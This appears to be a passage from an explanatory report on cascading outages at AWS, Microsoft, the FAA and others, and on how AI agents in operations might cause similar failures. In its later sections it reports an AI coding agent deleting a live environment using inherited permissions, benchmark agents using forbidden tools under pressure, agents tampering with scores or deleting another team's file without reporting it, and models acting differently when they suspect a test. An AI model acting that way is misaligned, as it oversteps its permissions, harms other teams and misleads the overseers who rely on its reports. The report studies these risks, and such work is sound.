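Both copies worked as programmed. The race needed more than one Enactor, so the spare copies AWS had added for reliability made the failure possible, as Perrow would expect. An agent could make A's mistake if it checked a grid's state, began a long series of switching actions and didn't check again before the last one.

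AWS engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and had restored the record by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began. But customers kept having trouble until 2:20 p.m.

### How an outage outlasts its cause

The delay began in EC2, the AWS service that rents out computers. A manager program holds a lease on each physical server and must use DynamoDB to check in with the server every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, these leases slowly ran out. Customers' existing machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

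When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". It was a metastable failure because the retries alone kept the system stuck after the missing DNS record was restored.

Waiting would not have helped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a manager can process 100 lease requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and the manager takes them in order without discarding expired ones. If 2,000 servers need leases at once, it completes the first 500 in time. The requests for the other 1,500 expire and go back in the queue every five minutes, which adds 300 requests a minute, three times what the manager can handle. From then on it works only on expired requests. If engineers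 emptied the queue and let in 400 servers at a time, each batch would take four minutes, and all the remaining servers would have leases within 15 minutes.

AWS's engineers did something similar, although they had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting some of the managers to clear their queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

The recovery then caused a new problem because a second program had built up a backlog of network settings to distribute, so new machines started up without a working connection. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, use health checks to find and remove any that seem broken. Machines whose settings had not arrived failed these checks, so the load balancers removed them, then put them back when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered an automatic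 failover that took working capacity out of service. Engineers brought the healthy machines back at 9:36 a.m. by turning off the automatic failover.

Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, waited much longer. Redshift's automation tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired but couldn't start the replacements. AWS restored the last of these databases at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after the DNS repair.

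AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test lease recovery, and slow incoming work when queues grow long.

### Azure, July 2026

In July 2026, maintenance automation at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, withdrew network routes from more devices than intended. Withdrawing a device's routes makes the rest of the network stop sending traffic through it. Engineers normally do this before maintenance so that traffic can move to other devices, but if the automation does it to too many devices at once, there may be no working path left for the traffic.

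Messageware, which sells email security software, concludes that a safety check will miss some errors if it examines a system's output but ignores what the person originally wanted. For example, an engineer might ask to take two routers out of service, and the automation might produce instructions for 20. Checking that each instruction is valid would not catch the mistake, but comparing the number of routers with the original request would.

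This blind spot could be larger with an AI agent. When an engineer asks for two routers, the check can compare the change against that number. An operator who asks an agent to "reduce congestion" gives no such number, so the check would need some other limit, such as a maximum number of devices per change.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was largely unavailable for almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026. The outage stemmed from a defect that Microsoft introduced in July when it updated the gateway servers that handle its traffic. The defect appeared only under heavy load. Parts of the software had to wait for the same lock, a mechanism that lets only one of them use a resource at a time, and the waiting used up the server's processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Load tests missed the defect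 because they had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft (2026), in its final report of 20 November, lists three conditions that exposed the defect:

- planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use;
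- traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had shifted to the Exchange gateways;
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal and says that it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

Constantin reports that the preliminary report of 15 November instead attributed the missing capacity to an "unrelated issue" that had taken nearly 14% of the gateway capacity out of service the day before the outage. Both explanations could be true if the maintenance caused the issue. But they suggest different remedies, because Microsoft can choose when to do maintenance and keep more servers running if it knows Teams might need them. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* treats the final report as replacing the earlier one.

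With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others would carry about 16% more traffic if they shared the load evenly, before counting any traffic from Teams. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each of those servers would have received about five times its usual load.

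This was also a metastable failure, since waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted. Constantin reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*, lists a failed containment system as a cause, along with the defect and the reduced capacity.

Microsoft normally undoes a bad update by rolling it back or by turning off the new feature with a software switch. Neither method worked quickly, because the defect was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. According to 365Fanatic, the impact lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. Some of the repairs Microsoft has promised will continue into 2027.

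The failure also delayed a feature that removes malicious messages after delivery, because the feature could not get current information about threats, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Microsoft later confirmed that some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes unused for more than 30 days had expired, and that the senders had received failure notices. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) had earlier assured readers that their email had survived.

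### The ground stop of 13 November

The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps planes from taking off. It lasted more than four hours, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). The FAA first said that a flood of data on its telecommunications network had destabilised old air traffic control equipment. This disrupted radar feeds and communication with aircraft at 17 of the 22 centres that control long-distance traffic.

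L3Harris (2026), the contractor that maintains the network, reported on 30 November that it had found an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made worse. The incompatibility caused a "flooding" of messages that overwhelmed the network. In many networks, each router tells all its neighbours about a change, so a connection that repeatedly fails and returns can produce many messages. This may have happened here, but L3Harris does not say so.

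NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports how FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described a technician's role in the outage at a House hearing on 1 December. Bedford said the L3Harris technician first tried to install the new equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, but the attempt failed. When the technician returned on 13 November, a fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from being set up properly. The technician did not know about the fault and forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called a "firestorm" of signals on a backup copper line, and the network shut down.

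Bedford's account and the L3Harris statement are compatible but differ in emphasis. L3Harris does not mention a forced change, and Bedford promised closer supervision of the contractor. Old equipment was part of the problem, but the outage began while a technician was installing its replacement. The FAA also had a financial interest in blaming old equipment, because the administration had asked Congress for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control just before the ground stop and raised the request to $50 billion a few days after it.

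A person made this change, so the ground stop is weaker evidence about automated decisions than the AWS or Azure outages. It shows more clearly than they do how far the effects of a local change can spread, because work at a single site in Arkansas disrupted most of the country's control centres. An AI agent that forced a change through despite an unexplained error could cause similar disruption.

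### Three earlier cases

The security company CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and the web company Cloudflare have each published a detailed account of a major outage. In all three outages, small changes to data or settings crashed software that had been running normally.

| | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change | New threat-detection data for security software on Windows | A usage policy with blank fields | Database permissions, which made a query return duplicate rows |
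| Why it caused crashes | The software supplied 20 values, but the data called for 21 | Newly added code could not handle blanks | A file doubled in size and passed a fixed limit |
| Reach | About 8.5 million computers | Every Google Cloud region, within seconds | The whole network, through a file that refreshed every five minutes |
| What slowed recovery | Staff had to repair many computers by hand | Restarting programs overloaded a database in the largest regions | Good and bad versions of the file alternated, so engineers first suspected an attack |

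CrowdStrike withdrew its data after 78 minutes, but this did not help computers that had already crashed and could no longer start properly. Reversing a change quickly therefore helps less if the change disables the machines that would receive the correction.

### What the outages share

Each design choice behind these outages is sensible on an ordinary day. AWS uses one DNS plan for a whole region because that makes capacity much simpler to manage. Google and Cloudflare send some changes everywhere within seconds or minutes because customers expect new settings to take effect quickly, and because a slow defence against attackers is of little use. However, these choices also mean that one bad instruction can cause damage across an entire region or network.

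Retries are useful because most errors on a network are brief. To stop retries from piling up, engineers usually make each program wait longer after every failure, for example one second, then two, then four, with a random amount added so that programs don't all retry at once. Google had not built these delays into the program that crashed. Power grids have a similar problem after a blackout, when heaters and fridges can all start at once, so operators reconnect customers in stages.

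Removing a machine that fails a health check helps only if the machine is broken and the others can take over its work. If the check is wrong, as it was at AWS, it removes good machines. If every machine is slow because the whole system is overloaded, removing the slowest makes the rest even slower. A health check should therefore stop removing machines once it has removed a certain share, because when most of a fleet seems to be failing, a shared cause is more likely than many separate faults.

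Recovery tools may depend on what has failed, and this is the hardest feature of these outages to notice in advance. During the 2025 outage, AWS engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could go further. AWS had a similar problem in December 2021, when its internal network became congested and engineers lost much of the live monitoring data they needed to find the cause. AWS runs monitoring, internal DNS and authorisation on that network, which is separate from the one customers use (AWS, 2021).

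A backup plan can fail in a way its designers did not consider. In October 2025, the AWS support site moved to another region as planned. It could also bypass an account-information system if that system stopped responding. But the system returned invalid information instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers who wanted to report problems.

An outage can also disable an AI agent that engineers need for the recovery. Suppose a company uses an agent to diagnose network faults and runs it in the same cloud region as the network. A regional outage would disable both. The company can avoid this by running the agent elsewhere, but it also has to check that the agent's logins, data feeds and network connections don't depend on the same region.

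### Was AI to blame in November 2026?

The Microsoft outage and the ground stop were two of three major failures in five days. The other, on Monday 16 November, disrupted online banking and payments at JPMorgan Chase for hours. That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on Fox News that AI was behind the failures. "I believe that it's the SI," Mullin said, using the administration's abbreviation of "super intelligence", its term for AI.

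*Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Mullin was relying on an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who theorized that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm systems that can't keep up. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated" and was 98% certain that they were not a cyberattack. If they were unrelated, AI could still have contributed to each, but no single AI system could have caused all three.

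Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and longtime critic of the AI industry, shares the contact's suspicion. He told Lichtenberg, "I doubt we are getting full candor for these incidents," and doubted that anyone had fully investigated them. Companies have reasons to leave embarrassing details out of a public report, and Microsoft changed its explanation of the missing capacity within five days. But Marcus called the view that AI was involved an intuition, and suggested that outside researchers might be able to test it using public logs.

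Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with a cyberattack or AI agents. The FAA had no sign of a cyberattack, and Chase said it had no evidence of one. Neither blamed AI in its explanation, but Lichtenberg does not quote either as ruling it out. Microsoft's denial leaves open whether programmers had used an AI tool to write or test the July update, which would be a much weaker connection than an agent making the change itself.

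Another report attributes the outages to rushed patches for security flaws that AI tools had found. This explanation is plausible in general, because a company that learns of many flaws at once has to choose between testing each patch thoroughly and fixing the flaws quickly. However, it fits the individual outages less well.

| Outage | Cause given by officials or the company | Conjecture about AI |
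|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect from a July update, exposed by heavy load and reduced capacity | An AI tool might have helped write the update, or found a flaw it was meant to fix |
| FAA, 13 November | A technician forced a change on a faulty line, and incompatible routers flooded the network | Nothing in the FAA or L3Harris account suggests a part for AI |
| Chase, 16 November | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to a release earlier that day | AI might have written the release, or a flaw found by AI might have prompted it |

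The patch theory is weakest for the ground stop, which began when a router was installed. At Microsoft, the update had passed its load tests and run for more than three months, and better-chosen test machines would probably have exposed the defect whether or not the update was urgent. The theory fits Chase best, because the failure came within hours of a release. To support it, Chase or its investigators would have to show what the release was for and which tests the bank skipped.

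Three big outages in five days may be a coincidence, since clusters are fairly common among random events. AWS lists 18 reports on major outages from 2011 to 2025, a little over one a year, and many of them are older than today's AI agents. If 20 organisations each averaged one outage a year that made national news, at random times, at least three of these outages would fall within a five-day span in about 40% of years. With ten organisations, the figure would be about 8%. The cluster is therefore weak evidence of a common cause, and how weak depends on how many organisations an observer would have included if they had had an outage that week.

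The available evidence from these outages shows that complex automated systems can spread a fault very widely, but it doesn't show that AI agents triggered any of the faults. Change records could settle much of the dispute, because they normally include which person or program wrote a change, who approved it and what tests it passed.

### Staged rollout and its limits

The usual defence against a bad update is staged rollout. A company sends the update to perhaps 1% of its machines, watches for errors, then moves to 10%, 50% and finally all of them. If something goes wrong, it stops and restores the old version. A defect that crashes machines as soon as they receive it, like the one in CrowdStrike's update, should harm only the first group. CrowdStrike already released new software versions in stages, but it sent detection data to all customers together until after the outage.

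A small first stage is much less likely to catch a rare defect. Suppose each machine has one chance in 1,000 per day of meeting the conditions that expose it. The chance that at least one machine in the first stage does so is

1 − e^(−*md*/1,000)

where *m* is the number of machines and *d* is the number of days.

| First stage | Chance of seeing the defect |
|---|---|
| 10 machines for a day | 1% |
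| 100 machines for a day | 10% |
| 1,000 machines for a day | 63% |
| 1,000 machines for three days | 95% |

Even a long first stage can miss a defect if nothing triggers it until later. Google had released its faulty code region by region, but the code did nothing harmful until someone added a policy with blank fields. The company therefore completed every stage without running the part that would fail. It could have found the problem by testing such a policy during the first stage.

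The first stage of a rollout also cannot show how the whole system will behave when every machine has the update. If one server in a hundred has a defect and fails, the other 99 each take on about 1% more traffic, and engineers see a minor fault. If all 100 have the defect, they can fail one after another for the same reason. Microsoft's outage required both heavy load and the same weakness across the fleet, so a small early stage would probably have looked safe. A company could reduce this risk by keeping some servers on the old version for months, but it would then have to maintain both versions.

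Staged rollouts also delay security fixes. If a company waits a day between each of ten stages, the last machines stay exposed to a known flaw nine days longer than the first. As people and AI find flaws faster, companies will be more tempted to shorten or skip stages. Some components also can't be changed in stages because there is only one of them. AWS could have tried a new Enactor program in one place first, but the region had only one main DynamoDB address, and a mistake there reached everyone who used it.

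A power grid company can't try out a switching action in stages, because a circuit breaker is either open or closed, and the effect of opening it depends on the state of the grid at that moment. The company can introduce an AI agent gradually, starting with a few substations. This would probably expose an agent that misreads its instruments or ignores a limit. But while most substations still have human operators or older controls, the test would reveal little about how hundreds of agents would react to one another. The company might not see that behaviour until the agents controlled most of the grid.

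## How much operational control AI agents have and how they behave with it

A power grid with hundreds of interacting AI agents is still hypothetical. Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents for grids on simulated networks, and they usually want a person to approve anything important. Cloud companies already let agents work on live systems. In December 2025, an agent at Amazon had more access than its owner intended, and a customer-facing service went down.

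An agent needs both access and reckless behaviour to do this kind of damage. Engineers can check access in advance by reading a list of permissions. Behaviour is harder to check, because a model can still make a mistake after handling a thousand tasks well.

### Grids, plants, warehouses and telecoms

*Grid-Mind* (2026) describes language-model agents for power system operations as still at an early stage. Its own agent does planning work: it reads a request to connect a new power station, runs up to five simulation tools in a row, and approves or rejects the request based on which limits the simulated grid would break. A mistake could lead to a bad construction decision, but the agent cannot open a breaker.

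Other designs restrict what the agent can do even inside the simulator. In *Grid-Orch* (2026), the language model can use only 36 defined tools and can't run its own code. Software between the model and the simulator checks that each request has the right form. These limits would stop an agent from taking an action that nobody had planned for, but not from taking an unwise one that the tools allow. On a live grid, the safety of this design would therefore depend on what the tools could do.

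*Grid-Agent* tests its solutions in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and automatically undoes changes that fail. Undoing a change is much easier in a simulator, which can return to an earlier state exactly. On a real grid, closing a breaker again doesn't reverse the other disconnections that opening it caused.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) considers what transmission grid operators would need before using AI agents in operations. Agents would have to complete long chains of simulations, recover from their own errors and trace every summary back to the underlying data. Their access should depend on the user's role, and a person should explicitly approve critical actions. The paper proposes a way to evaluate agents on these requirements but leaves the experiments for later.

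Some narrower AI systems already control physical equipment without human approval for each action. Google first used AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, then in 2018 let it apply them directly, within safety limits set by staff. In 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning controller adjust the valves of a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Amazon uses an AI model to coordinate the routes of its warehouse robots. More conventional software adjusts antenna settings in mobile networks and assigns containers to driverless vehicles at some ports.

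These controllers, like the agents in the power-network competitions, are much narrower than language-model agents. The examples don't show what companies in these sectors let language-model agents do today. CISA's guidance places language models mainly in business networks, where an agent could still affect a plant indirectly, for example by drafting a maintenance schedule that staff follow without much thought.

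### Agents in cloud operations

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the work of keeping online services running. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do this work, lists Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent as examples.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent in daily use at Amazon. Somarouthu's team runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, and uses a version of Kiro to investigate alarms. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off, indicating that a model's responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent posted a diagnosis with its evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

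The agent has read-only access to the company's AWS accounts. It can also use tools for tickets, software pipelines, code review and Slack. 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, and Somarouthu says the rest can be "gated", meaning put behind a check. The agent mostly advises rather than acting alone, although it posts to tickets by itself.

The 96.9% figure is a better measure of what the agent usually does than of the risk it poses. Out of 1,000 calls, 31 do something other than read. If all 31 add comments to tickets, the worst outcome is a misleading comment, but if one of them can delete a database, the risk is high even if the other 999 are harmless. The read-only accounts are therefore better evidence of safety than the percentage, because they limit what the agent can do.

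Somarouthu's team has also addressed some problems that arise when many agents work together. Ten agents looking into the same incident share a record of what they have reported, so they file one ticket instead of ten. When a question is hard to judge, the team asks models from three companies and collects more evidence if they disagree. This should catch some of the mistakes that copies of a single model would share.

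However, the system's shared memory could spread an error. Each correction from an engineer goes into every later session, which helps if the correction is right. Somarouthu admits that the process for collecting these lessons has failed, and that it once accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson would reach every agent at once, much like a bad configuration file. Agents with read-only accounts would then make similar wrong diagnoses, and agents with permission to make changes could make similar wrong repairs.

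### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Kiro had much wider access in an incident eight months earlier. The Decoder, citing a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, describes a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a system used by AWS customers. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro, the AI coding assistant, normally needs approval from two people before it deploys a change. In the case of the outage, it inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer operating it, and a configuration error made its access broader than intended.

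Amazon blames the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to its reply, the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and says that no customer contacted it about it. It argues that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

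The press account and Amazon's reply differ mainly in what they call the cause. Gizmodo quotes Amazon's description of the incident as "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It was probably both, since either narrower permissions or a more cautious choice by Kiro would have prevented it. Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the environment but don't explain why it chose to. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it too, but might have tried a smaller repair first or asked a colleague.

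Accounts conflict more sharply over whether it happened more than once. The Decoder reports that several employees confirmed a second incident, involving another Amazon assistant called Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Gizmodo reports that Kiro was involved both times and that the earlier incident affected no customer-facing AWS service. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could all be accurate if the other incident stayed inside the company, but Amazon has not said so.

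In March 2026, there was another disagreement, this time about AI's role in a separate series of incidents at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference to AI before the staff meeting to discuss the document. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Without the change records, outsiders can't tell whether the reference was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

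In the December interruption, an agent with an ordinary goal and too much access acted on a drastic idea. The incident supports the claim that agents can use their access recklessly, but it provides almost no evidence about cascades, because the disruption was very mild and didn't spread beyond a single billing tool.

### When the safe tool stops working

*PropensityBench* tests what agents do when the permitted way of finishing a job fails. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, wrote 979 scenarios and ran each with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. A run goes like this:

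1. The agent gets a task and two tools that would both complete it. One is safe. The instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would do.
2. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so there is no point in trying to fix the request.
3. The agent has up to 12 turns to try again, gather information, give up or use the forbidden tool.
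4. If it hasn't used the forbidden tool, it receives a message that raises the pressure, and gets up to 12 more turns. There are 12 such messages. Under time pressure, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders rise from automatic notifications to senior executives.

A run counts as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues tested 12 models, then repeated the test after they gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warning about its effects unchanged.

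| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases. Because the models could identify the rule, many of these failures would count more as misalignment than as honest mistakes under the definitions of Shah and colleagues. General ability had almost no correlation with the results, so more capable models were no safer.

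The column with harmless names is probably the most relevant to infrastructure. In one scenario, the forbidden tool's name changed from a phrase about forcing "privilege escalation" to one about enabling direct access to logs. Dangerous commands in a control room usually have dull names too. "Open breaker" is a routine command that is occasionally disastrous, so its name would give little warning to an agent that relies on alarming words to recognise danger.

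The test probably exaggerates how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary work, because the safe tool never recovers. It also gives the agent many more chances to misbehave under pressure, since the score without pressure covers only the first 12 turns and a full run can last 156. An agent with a constant 5% chance of misbehaving at each of the 13 stages would fail 49% of runs even if it ignored every pressuring message. So the rise from 19% to 47% can't all be attributed to pressure. But the messages do seem to have had an effect, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after one.

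GPT-4o also gave up on the task at about half of the pressure levels. In a plant, this would be desirable if giving up meant calling an operator, who could repair the safe tool or cancel the task. In the test, giving up only led to the next message, so an agent like this might do much better in a well-run control room than it did in the test.

The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gathers resources. None involves running a grid or a factory. The models are also old. Scale AI's *PropensityBench* (2025), the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists the same 12 models and was last updated on 25 November 2025.

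### Newer tests of pressure

*MemeEconomy* (2026) finds a similar effect in somewhat newer models. It puts agents in a simulated economy and compares how they behave in normal conditions and under pressure to survive. All ten models misbehaved more under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The increase was 21.7 points for GPT-5.1 and 18.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.9 for Mistral-Small. If pressure had no effect and each model were equally likely to move either way, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would be about 1 in 500.

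An agent that manages substations would face more mundane pressures than economic survival, such as a deadline, a supervisor who wants the line back in service, or a tool that keeps timing out. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) creates conditions closer to these. Its agents work for more than 50 steps without human correction, and its faulty tools sometimes return temporary errors or incomplete answers. An agent in the field would encounter such faults far more often than a tool that fails permanently.

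*Instrumental Choices* (2026) goes further in separating the causes. It gives agents seven kinds of task, each with a clearly marked official procedure, and changes one condition at a time: whether the official procedure is blocked, whether the agent has permission to use another, how useful the short cut is and how much is at stake. This could show, for example, whether an agent takes a short cut because the official procedure has failed or because the short cut is quicker. Making a plant's tools more reliable could fix the first problem but not the second.

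### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The security company Gray Swan has tested how often current models cheat to complete more everyday tasks. The test is part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. The result is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

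| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

One of Faisal's examples closely resembles the infrastructure scenario. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of ready-made software components that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The agent solved its own problem by creating one for the other team. The agent in the four-line grid did much the same when it relieved line A by using up the spare capacity on line B.

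It is hard to generalize from these results about how AI agents behave, because the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Among Google's models alone, the cheating rate ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. A company that approves an agent with one model and later switches to a cheaper one may therefore end up with an agent that behaves very differently. Somarouthu's team can change the model behind its triage agent at any time, and already gives simpler work to fast, inexpensive models. That is reasonable with read-only accounts, but it would be much riskier if those models could change live systems.

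The exact figures are uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be several times higher or lower than the rates of models near it in the table. Gray Swan also chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, and many real tasks offer no such opportunity. Even so, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 tasks a day with similar opportunities to cheat could expect about eight cases of cheating daily.

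Reports from users suggest that similar things happen outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is much more selective. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly went against what its user wanted, 25 of which combine overreach with some deception. Neither collection records how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so they show that such incidents occur but not how often.

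### Repairing cloud services

An agent can also do damage by being bad at the job. In recent tests of cloud repair, agents were better at finding faults than at fixing them.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) runs a simulated service for a long time and sends the agent a stream of noisy alerts. New faults can arrive before the agent has dealt with the old ones, and some come from changes to code or configuration. It compares ten methods using two underlying models, and the best scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often identified the failed component, but as the load increased they rarely repaired it in time.

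*Incident-Arena* (2026) uses 20 human-written repair tasks and also finds much room for improvement. It cites ITBench-AA, a benchmark of business IT tasks on which the leading models of 2026 scored below 50%.

An agent can score low on these tests without posing a high risk. If it diagnoses a fault correctly and then does nothing, engineers are no worse off and may save time, but if it restarts the wrong database, it creates a second fault. In the worst case, an agent that misunderstands an overload keeps restarting servers and so sustains it. To judge the danger, a company would need to know how often agents made the service worse, which an overall score doesn't show.

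The results explain why Somarouthu's team uses its agent for diagnosis. These agents read logs well, and a wrong conclusion does little harm as long as an engineer checks it. The results also suggest that agents won't soon be able to contain large outages by themselves, because they did worst under the overlapping faults and rising load that such outages involve.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise about the bullwhip effect, which human players reliably produce. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and work together to keep costs down. Each sees local orders and stock, and deliveries take time.

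One reason is that they forget about orders already on the way, known as the supply line. Suppose a shop wants 100 crates in stock but has only 60, and deliveries take three days. It orders 40 more than it sells. Stock is still short on each of the next two days, so it orders an extra 40 each time. Once all three orders arrive, stock peaks at 180. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Croson and Donohue that removed the usual business reasons for the bullwhip effect. Prices stayed constant, nothing had to be rationed, and every player knew the pattern of demand. The swings remained, partly because players still undercounted the supply line.

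Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that language-model agents make the same mistake. Their orders also varied widely when researchers repeated the game. One team added limits such as budget caps to stop the agents from over-ordering. But agents that negotiated with one another could reduce the bullwhip effect, so more communication between agents isn't always dangerous.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) treats this inconsistency as a separate problem, an "agent-driven bullwhip". An agent may order a different amount each time even when demand and stock are identical. The next company's agent may then amplify this random change as if sales had changed.

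These tests come closest to addressing what happens when several agents share a system. *MANGO Arena* (2026) goes furthest, putting a language-model agent in charge of each company in a disrupted supply chain. It directly tests whether agents cause failures that none of them intends. Software blocks and records every attempt to break the rules, so researchers can see what agents would have done with wider permissions.

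The supply-line mistake is easy to fix. A shop can subtract the crates already on order with one line of code, and an agent could be required to use it. Random variation in an agent's choices is harder to remove, and it limits how much a test can reveal. An agent that makes a dangerous choice in 1% of runs has about an 82% chance of completing 20 runs without making one.

### Applying these results to a live plant

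A test like *PropensityBench* supplies only one of the numbers a plant would need to estimate its risk. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a year and the approved method fails in 1% of them. The agent then has 100 chances to take a forbidden shortcut. If it tries to in a tenth of those cases, roughly o3's rate under pressure, it will make ten attempts a year. If its account permits only one in 20 of those actions, one will succeed about every two years. If the agent inherits an engineer's full permissions, as Kiro did, all ten could succeed.

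All of these numbers except the o3 rate are invented, but they show where there is little evidence. The tests measure how agents behave in situations that give them a reason to misbehave, but not how often such situations arise in a real control room or how much the agent's account would let it do. Both could differ enormously between two companies using the same model.

Models may also behave differently in real use than in tests. *Instrumental Choices* points out that leading models can reason about whether they are in a test and may act differently if they think so. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will understate the risk. The contrived scenarios tend to overstate it, because few real tools fail forever while executives send increasingly desperate messages. It is hard to say which error is larger. The tests are most useful for comparing models and finding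 weaknesses, such as the reliance on alarming names, and much less useful for predicting how many accidents a plant will have.

A company could better estimate how often an agent would make dangerous choices by testing it on a simulator of the company's equipment, with the same tools and account permissions as in the control room. Engineers would disable the approved method at random moments, add a realistic deadline and see whether the agent waited, asked for help or found another way. They should use ordinary names for the dangerous commands and repeat each situation many times. If the agent made no dangerous choice in 300 independent runs, they could be 95% confident that the true rate in those situations was below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a dangerous choice.

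The next step would be a trial in which the agent receives live data but can only make proposals. Operators would run the grid as usual, and engineers would simulate what would have happened if the operators had followed the agent's proposals. The trial would show how often real work gives the agent a reason to misbehave, which laboratory tests can't show. It would also compare the agent's errors with the operators' errors in the same weeks, and the optimists' case depends on that comparison.

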